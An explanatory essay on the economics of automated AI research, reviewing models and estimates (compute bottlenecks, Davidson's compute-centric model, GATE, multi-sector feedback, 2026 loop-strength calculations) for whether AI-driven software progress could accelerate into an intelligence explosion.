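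Davidson based this range on his intuitions about the ceiling, informed by conversations with AI researchers, so it is not independent evidence that the ceiling is high. He claims that differences within the range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times the labour. A difference that large could determine whether a year of research feels fast or overwhelming.

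Davidson has better reasons for distrusting the manufacturing figure. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. None of the eight has seen this happen, but if their guess is right, better researchers alone would speed up progress by more than a ceiling of 5.7 allows.

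Longer-run studies tend to find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab within days or weeks. A sceptic could reply that factories often adapt by buying different machines, which a lab with fixed hardware can't do, and that new research methods would need testing.

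Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute could arrive within a year on fixed hardware.

### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind and later for the others.

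Their method assumes that a lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will produce the research it wants. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab with σ = 2 will use 100 times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill will grow tenfold relative to its wage bill. A lab with σ = 0.5 will use only about three times as much, and its compute bill will shrink by about two-thirds relative to wages. σ can therefore be inferred from how compute per employee responds to relative prices.

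Measuring these quantities took a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu inferred the number of researchers from estimates of each company's total headcount, assuming that researchers were a constant share of staff. They took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

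The weakest figure was the one for research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at one-third of its training spending. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every lab in every year, using Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that went into each lab's published models.

They then estimated σ twice, once using total research compute and once using the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run. They calculated that number by dividing the lab's research compute by the compute needed to train its leading models.

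| Data | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the main estimates, total research compute is a strong substitute for labour, while frontier-sized experiments are close to perfect complements to it. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

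The definition of compute reverses the answer because it changes whether compute or labour was getting cheaper relative to the other. Measured in calculations, compute fell sharply in price relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If a calculation becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 100-fold, one frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Measured in such experiments, compute appears to be something labs are paying more and more for because they can't do without it.

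Neither estimate is solid. Because research compute is always one-third of training compute in these data, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is partly automatic. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculate compute prices, and the alternative calculation gives 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. With equal weights, though, 0.89 still allows a ceiling of around 300.

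Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but adding the size of frontier models to the regression changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct. They conclude that the prospects for a software explosion depend on whether progress requires experiments near frontier scale or researchers can learn enough from smaller ones.

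In Whitfill and Wu's equations, when σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only that r be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises. If β were negative, human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

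Even in the middle case, fixed compute could prevent an explosion without imposing a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill give compute a two-thirds weight in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When compute is fixed, that weight divides r by three, which puts all their central estimates of r below 1.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI systems doing research might need fewer or smaller experiments than human researchers. They could think harder about each design, stop unpromising runs early and predict large-scale results from small tests. Davidson points out that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

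Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred leading chips is small compared with a frontier training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Tests of this size may be just large enough to show which ideas will work at the frontier. A lab with a fixed amount of hardware couldn't keep making them larger.

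Some improvements need almost no experiments. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a central calculation in language models by moving less data in memory. The calculation gives the same result, so researchers can check the method without training a large model. AI could also improve the tools and instructions that a finished model works with. Davidson argues that the acceleration could continue if just one route to better AI avoided the computing bottleneck, because a lab with abundant AI labour will choose the route that uses it best.

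However, these routes would have to yield large gains. Once a lab has made its code as fast as the chips allow, further gains have to come from somewhere else. AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed supply has to divide it between running them and running experiments. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AI systems work through an experiment's calculations in their own reasoning instead of running the experiment. This shows that labour can replace experiments in principle, but it would almost certainly take far more compute than the experiment itself.

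### What a low ceiling implies about the past

The CES formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, which makes a low ρ hard to reconcile with the history of AI. Suppose ρ is −0.4, the two inputs are in balance today, and an earlier lab had the same researchers but only a hundredth of the compute. Unlimited extra researchers would then have raised that lab's research effort by just 44 percent. But labs with far less compute than today's competed hard for researchers and seem to have gained a great deal from them. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited researchers would have raised the earlier lab's effort more than fivefold, which is easier to believe.

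Labs also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, whereas that share should have shrunk if labour and compute were strong complements.

Those who think compute is a bottleneck can avoid both problems by counting frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute. The earlier lab had much less compute, but its frontier models were also much smaller, so it could run roughly as many of these experiments as a lab can now. Each experiment has become more expensive, so this version of the argument predicts growing spending on compute.

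This defence still implies that researchers' speed and skill matter a great deal up to the present human level and then almost stop mattering just above it, which would be an odd coincidence. Researchers ten times slower than today's would presumably make much less progress with the same chips. Labs pay very high salaries for top researchers and also want more chips, so both inputs are clearly scarce today, but that is little evidence of what would happen if only one of them increased a thousandfold.

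### Gains that accumulate over time

The CES ceiling describes what a lab can do at one moment, with a given number of experiments. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab might be able to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips.

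In that case, both inputs to the CES formula grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as the software improves. The condition for acceleration is then that r is above 1, as it was when labour was the only input.

The argument weakens if better software helps experiments less than it helps AI researchers. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software reduces the computing power an experiment needs by only 0.5 percent. If the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one eventually limits the rate of progress, so r has to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating. With an r of 1.2, each 1 percent improvement would have to reduce the computing power an experiment needs by at least 0.83 percent.

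Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warned that software progress might not much reduce the computing power needed for experiments. Labs have tended to use efficiency gains to train more capable models, rather than to train equally capable ones with less compute. If researchers need to test increasingly capable models, each experiment may take as much compute as before. A lab could keep its test models at the same capability for a while and run more tests, but this would help only if the results still applied to the models it eventually wanted to build.

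### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on where past progress came from. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period.

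The researchers could account for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency. Most changes helped by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before the transformer. Even with generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

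Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

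Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from buying more chips. If a lab trains the same kind of transformer every year with a larger budget, its algorithms appear to improve each year compared with an LSTM, even though they haven't changed. That apparent progress would stop if the lab couldn't add chips. Estimates of r based on past efficiency gains may therefore be too high for such a lab.

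Even if a lab could not add hardware, it could already have an enormous amount. If its AI researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the lab could get most of the benefit immediately. Finding such a design would be harder than using it, because its benefits may look modest in small tests.

Josephson's review describes algorithmic advances that need large scale to show their benefit. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, offered little visible benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. His team also combined three improvements that work at any scale and got a 3.5-fold gain on a small model, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. Josephson concludes that the pace of takeoff depends on how easily AI can discover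 advances that need scale.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues are in one respect more encouraging for small experiments, because a careful researcher could have spotted the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM without a frontier training run. The trend was already visible in their models, the largest of which had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But extrapolating so far from such small models makes the 352-fold figure uncertain, and a slight error in the measured trend would change it considerably. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of the recent progress.

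### Measuring substitution inside a lab

More company-level data like Whitfill and Wu's might not settle the value of ρ, because wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together. Theory also leaves much of the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but defers a full account of compute's different roles to future work.

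Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ. The budgets would have to differ a lot. With equal weights, cutting a team's compute to a tenth reduces its research effort to 32 percent if ρ is 0, 28 percent if it is −0.2, and 24 percent if it is −0.4. Differences that small would be hard to detect among teams of varying talent. Cutting compute to a hundredth reduces effort to 10, 6 and 4 percent respectively, and these relative differences are large enough to be easier to detect.

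A lab could get closer to the case that matters by also varying the number of AI agents each team can use. If teams with 100 times as many agents and the same experimental budget achieved only four times as much, that would suggest ρ is near Epoch's value, while a tenfold gain would suggest it is near 0. The trial would need to last long enough for teams to change how they work, since a team that has just lost most of its chips will at first keep planning the kinds of experiments it ran before. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries secret until the trial ended, or those with more compute would help the others.

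Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Researchers could rank a set of new methods using small models, then see whether the ranking holds as the models grow. If it usually does, a lab could replace many large experiments with small ones. The last step would require a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies have a commercial reason to run the test, because they could use the result to decide how to divide their chips between running AI researchers and running experiments.

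## Models in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and research

A lab that runs short of computing power can buy more chips. Suppose r, the return to research, is 0.8, so automated software research would slow down if the stock of chips were fixed. If each 1 percent gain in software efficiency also earns enough to buy 0.3 percent more chips, the lab's AI labour grows by 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.3 gives 1.04, just above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates.

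How many chips each improvement in AI pays for depends on how much customers and investors will spend on better AI and how quickly suppliers can deliver the chips.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of this wider loop for Open Philanthropy, which he introduced in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

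effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson assumed that AI trained with more effective compute can do more cognitive tasks. These include office work and the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what he sees.

Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could do 20 percent of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He thought starting at 5 percent would be too early, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles could reach it, and starting at 50 percent would be too late, because AI might already have transformed the economy. AI that could do 20 percent of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He counted a task as one AI could do once firms would profit from giving it to AI and could make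 the necessary changes within a year if they made doing so a priority. The measure therefore shows what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what firms use it for.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was weak and inconsistent. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to go from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested only about 100 times as much.

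In the model, investment grows slowly until AI can do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, when companies and governments recognize its value. World spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. Raising this share can quickly increase training compute about tenfold, but only once. Further progress has to come from higher spending, better chips and better software.

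AI also speeds up its own development by doing part of the research. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output if AI works at the same pace. If AI labour is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research, output can rise eightfold. When AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The cube comes from Davidson's assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is two-thirds. Most of the speed-up comes late in the takeoff, because automating 20 percent of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, while automating 75 percent multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

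Davidson applied the same reasoning to world output, which helps pay for larger training runs. He also allowed for shortages of physical equipment. He guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise world output about 6-fold but speed up chip research about 100-fold.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with no help from AI | 8 years |
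| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with different inputs | 3 years |

The median is shorter than the best-guess case partly because AI may be able to automate research before most other work. Four-fifths of the simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model left out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deploying AI.

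The model also implies that takeoff will be faster if advanced AI is easy to build, because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began. A lab could then cross much of the gap by using a larger share, without waiting for new factories.

### What has changed since 2023

Some of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected the wake-up in about 2034 and AI able to do all cognitive tasks in 2043. In 2023, the blog already called the first date much too late. Davidson also assumed that chip spending would double every three years, which is growth of 26 percent a year. The four largest cloud companies planned to raise capital spending by 77 percent in 2026 alone, although some of that money isn't for AI chips.

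Davidson estimated the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By his rough measure, automating 6 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. AI's revenue is far below that, so investors seem to have ramped up spending on AI well before firms automated this much work, perhaps because of what they expected AI to be able to do soon.

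Davidson also assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) cites studies, two of them older than his report, that put the doubling time for training efficiency at 9 to 16 months. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, and both chip spending and calculations per dollar double every three years, effective compute doubles twice a year. A thousandfold increase then takes about five years, compared with about eight in Davidson's simple estimate. The faster rate may be too high for this estimate, because some of the measured gains came from training larger models.

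Updated inputs bring the takeoff forward and probably shorten it, but they don't show how large the gap is, which is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Astral Codex Ten found that the online version of the model no longer produced an intelligence explosion with its "conservative" settings.

### GATE, a model that chooses how much to invest

Davidson had to guess how quickly investment would grow. In *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a hypothetical planner chooses how much the whole world invests. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner builds another data centre if the extra consumption it allows later is worth more than the consumption people give up now. Investors in competitive markets might spend similar amounts if they had the same information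 and received all the benefits of their investments.

More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. For example, if AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5 percent of tasks. The extra output can then pay for more compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. About 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the planner has to keep investing just to maintain it.

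Rapid expansion is expensive in the model. If x is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, the average cost of each new unit rises by a factor of:

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

Here a and χ determine how quickly costs rise. With a = 1 and χ = 3, each added unit costs about 1.6 times the normal price if the stock grows by half in a year, 2.3 times if it doubles, and more than 10 times if it grows to five times its size.

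Epoch AI reports that even with these costs, the planner may invest more than 10 percent of world output in compute, about 50 times the actual level when the model came out. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because the planner expects a huge return later. During automation, economic growth in the model is 2 to 20 times the recent real-world average of about 3 percent a year.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains why the planner is willing to wait. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation could let AI produce much of what that money buys. If a year of full automation is worth $50 trillion, spending $25 trillion pays off when it brings full automation forward by more than six months, ignoring interest. GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. The four cloud companies planned capital spending for 2026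 equal to about 3 percent of that.

Growth also accelerates well before full automation. With the default settings, it can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. Tasks are complements in the model, with σ at about 0.6, which creates bottlenecks, but AI labour increases fast enough to outweigh them.

### Reading GATE's predictions

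Potlogea and Ho call the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tested three changes that make the model more conservative. The first reduces the planner's expected benefit from research, since companies can't capture the full value of their discoveries. The second gives the planner an even chance of learning that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

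The first change hardly affected investment in 2025. Adding the second lowered it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, which is still many times what the world actually spends. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks and still passed 30 percent around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho take the difference between the model and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that investors see obstacles the model leaves out, a possibility they accept. In GATE, AI can eventually replace people in every task without robots or other special equipment, so an investor who expects robots to take another 20 years has good reason to spend less than the model does.

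GATE also leaves out features that would make growth faster, such as AI-driven research outside computing. Software can't take off by itself in the model, because improving it by several orders of magnitude within a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent that year. Researchers therefore can't use GATE to decide between a software explosion and a slower explosion that depends on buying chips.

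In its guide to GATE, Epoch AI warns that the model's results are not its own forecasts. They depend on the chosen assumptions, and the program sometimes fails to find the best investment plan. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI recommends changing the inputs slightly to check for a calculation error. GATE seems most useful for showing that large investments could make sense before AI earns much, and much less useful for predicting their size.

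### Research sectors that speed each other up

Better software can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for when a network of research sectors accelerates. The condition depends on how strongly progress in each sector helps research in the others, and on how much research the extra economic output pays for.

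In a simple case with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 percent gain in software leads to a further 0.6 percent gain, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That leads to another 0.36 percent, then 0.22 percent, and so on. The gains, including the first, add up to 2.5 percent, so software can't sustain an acceleration alone. Chips have the same feedback, so they can't sustain one alone either.

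Now let a 1 percent gain in either sector also lead to a 0.5 percent gain in the other. If software improves by 1 percent and chips don't improve at first, the gains continue like this:

| Round | Gain in software | Gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 percent | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 percent | 0.50 percent |
| 2 | 0.61 percent | 0.60 percent |
| 3 | 0.67 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 10 | 1.30 percent | 1.30 percent |

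The gains soon become nearly equal and then grow by 10 percent per round, because each sector receives 0.6 from itself and 0.5 from the other. The four feedback numbers form a matrix:

| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| To chips | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Its dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, the factor by which the gains eventually multiply in each round. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1, just as it does in a single sector if loop strength is above 1. Someone who measured only the first round in software would see the gain fall from 1 percent to 0.6 percent and might conclude that the process was dying out.

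Each sector has to help the other. When each sector's feedback on itself is 0.6, the eigenvalue is 0.6 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-feedbacks. If chips help software by 0.5 but software helps chips by only 0.1, the eigenvalue is about 0.82, and the gains fade because it is below 1.

Research funded by extra income can make up for weak technical feedback between sectors. With cross-feedbacks of 0.3, the eigenvalue is 0.9. But if a 1 percent gain in either sector also raises economic output, and the extra income pays for enough research to add 0.06 percent to both, the eigenvalue rises to 1.02. Either the technical or the economic feedback alone would leave it below 1.

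### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years.

A rough calculation shows how growth could accelerate when AI does only 5 percent of chip research. The history of Moore's law suggests an r of about 5 for chips. If σ is 1, so that tasks are neither complements nor substitutes, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort on chips by 0.05 percent. With an r of 5, this makes chips 0.25 percent better. If r for software is 0.8, the same increase in AI labour makes software 0.8 percent better. Together, these gains increase AI labour by another 1.05 percent without any extra spending on chips. Growth accelerates because this is slightly more than the initial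 1 percent.

This result can fail if the tasks are complements, because extra AI labour then helps chip research less and less as the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. The total falls below 1 once 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort on chips by less than 0.04 percent. AI can avoid this by taking over more of the human tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but the models can't determine how fast it will advance.

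The date of the singularity depends on how long the first doubling of efficiency takes, as well as on the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 1.1 and β is 1 in both sectors, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling. A singularity within six years would then require the first doubling to take less than five months. If the first doubling took a year, the singularity would be about 15 years away.

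The six years also start only once AI can do all software research, and no lab has claimed to have reached that point. I would treat the simulation as evidence that a small amount of automation outside software can make a large difference. I wouldn't read it as a forecast for the early 2030s.

### Limits on money, chips and power

The four cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 0.7 percent of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion a year. If that spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent of world output in about five years. That would be roughly 14 times its present share, or just over one factor of ten, compared with Davidson's best guess of four factors of ten for the gap.

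The share of output spent on AI can rise a long way only once, as can the share of chips used in the largest training run. After that, AI spending can grow no faster than the economy, and the rest of the acceleration would have to come from cheaper chips, better software or faster economic growth. Much of the recent surge in spending comes from investors moving money into AI from other uses, so it is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

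Chips also take time to make. According to GATE's sources, a chip factory starts production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction begins. Labs can get some chips sooner by outbidding other customers, but eventually they need new factories. In the two-sector example, neither software nor chips can keep accelerating alone, so software progress is held back until chips improve, however fast its own rounds are. If each round takes two years and the gains grow by 10 percent per round, the gains take almost 15 years to double.

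GATE represents such delays as higher prices, so its planner can get any number of chips almost immediately by paying enough. In practice, a buyer who pays more can get a factory to run at night or another customer to give up its order, but can't get chips from a factory that doesn't exist yet. The model therefore probably overstates how fast compute could grow in the first few years.

Power could be an even tighter limit. If the planner spent half of the $25 trillion on Nvidia's H100 chips, at GATE's price of about $30,000 each, it could buy more than 400 million. At up to 700 watts each, they would use nearly 300 gigawatts, about 8 percent of the world's average electricity generation, before counting cooling. China has added more generating capacity than that in a single year, but most of it was solar and wind, which produce far less than their full capacity on average. Supplying 300 gigawatts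 around the clock, and connecting it to data centres, would probably take any country several years.

GATE doesn't model electricity supply directly. It caps computation based on how much heat the planet can safely absorb, but that cap is equivalent to several quadrillion H100 chips. The *GATE* paper lists electricity and chip manufacturing among the limits that future versions should include.

A single training run may also reach a size limit before the world runs out of chips. The paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. Davidson's median guess for AI able to do every cognitive task was 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. If both estimates are right, better software has to make up the remaining factor of 10^5 to 10^8, no matter how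 much a lab can spend.

These limits mostly slow the loop rather than permanently weaken it. A shortage of power stations lasts only until companies build more, which high prices encourage them to do. But a delay of several years is about as long as Davidson's median takeoff, so it could easily double the total time. Such delays also make it more important whether software progress can accelerate on the chips that labs already own.

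### The value that labs don't capture

A lab can use only part of the value its AI creates to buy chips. If an agent saves a customer $100, the customer pays $20 for it, and serving the customer costs the lab $5, the lab has $15 left for research and new equipment. Competition from similar models can reduce this further within months.

Davidson's model skips this step by linking spending on training to world output. GATE's planner counts every benefit to society, including the $80 that the customer keeps. Potlogea and Ho's first change reduces the expected benefit of research, but the planner still gets the full value of the work AI does, which may be why the change hardly affected investment in 2025.

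A lab that captures a small share of the value its AI creates will have a smaller research budget, but that budget can still grow just as fast in percentage terms. If the lab always keeps 15 percent of the value, its budget doubles whenever the value doubles. The feedback from earnings to research weakens when the lab's share falls as AI improves. If the share drops by 30 percent each time the value doubles, the budget grows by only 40 percent, so the elasticity of the budget to the value of AI is about 0.5 instead of 1.

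In the opening example, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raised earnings enough to buy 0.3 percent more chips. Halving this to 0.15 percent gives 0.8 × 1.15, or 0.92, which is below 1, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Fierce price competition could therefore spread the benefits of AI more widely while slowing takeoff.

Customers may also put some of their savings from using AI into research. A drug company that saves $80 on each task might hire more chemists, and any better drugs they developed would increase economic output. In a network like Davidson and colleagues', research outside AI can still contribute to the loop, but it affects AI much less directly than a lab's spending on chips does.

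Investors pay for many of a lab's chips in advance, so the loop could also weaken suddenly if they decided that competitors or customers would keep most of the value.

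## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Most estimates used in models of automated research come from years when AI did little of the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used newer figures and concluded that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These findings are compatible, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

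### Three factors multiplied together

Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three elasticities:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

The loop keeps accelerating on its own only if the product is above 1. The calculation leaves out the slower loop in which AI's earnings pay for more chips.

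The return to research, r, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The last factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

The middle factor therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have had to become about 15 percent more productive when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

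Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 percent per point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounding 9 percent over 16 points gives a factor of about four.

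Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must then double too to keep progress at the same percentage rate, because ideas have become harder to find. At 9 percent per point, the added points raise effort by only about half, so progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips. The loop strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

### How much the estimate could change

The value of r depends on which study of algorithmic progress is right. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table shows the value of r that each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

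| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Loop strength if the actual gain is 9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42 percent | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.83 | 18 percent | 0.49 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15 percent | 0.59 |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate that includes later stages of training) | 2.1 | 7 percent | 1.2 |

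The last row would put AI research above the threshold, but it doesn't fit well with the other numbers. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. If efficiency had also grown 10-fold a year and the factor of 6.5 were right, the best ECI score should have risen by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI found a rise of about 15. Lowering the factor to match the observed rise reduces the loop strength to about 0.74. With the original factor, a threefold efficiency gain each year predicts a rise of 17 points a year, which is much closer to what Epoch AI found.

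Research effort may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't include this in r, because no lab publishes how much it spends running AI for research. If effort is more than tripling each year while efficiency still triples, r is lower than 1.

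The middle factor has the least evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported is very likely too high. In addition, the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8. Staff are also only one input to research. If their work has a third of the weight and compute has the rest, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per ECI point. This gives a loop strength of 0.19.

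A lab's spending offers another way to estimate this factor. Older research on the trade-off between training and running AI suggests that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. A lab that buys the cheapest useful mix of inputs will spend more on those that contribute more, so the share of its budget spent on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. By this estimate, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 percent threshold. If one ECI point is worth only 15 percent more copies, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

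All these figures are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the gain from the latest ECI point could be well above 9 percent even if the average is right. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's coauthors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. It could accelerate even while growth slows in the broad capabilities that raise economic output.

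Suppose growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up from 50 to 100 percent a year, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency now raises broad capability by only 0.1 percent, down from 0.4 percent. Growth in broad capability then falls from about 20 to about 10 percent a year. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising code, but progress in other jobs required data that nobody had collected.

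AI has improved fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check. On one benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce results, success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Much of AI research, such as making a training program run faster, is easy to check in this way. But some of these gains are limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most double its speed.

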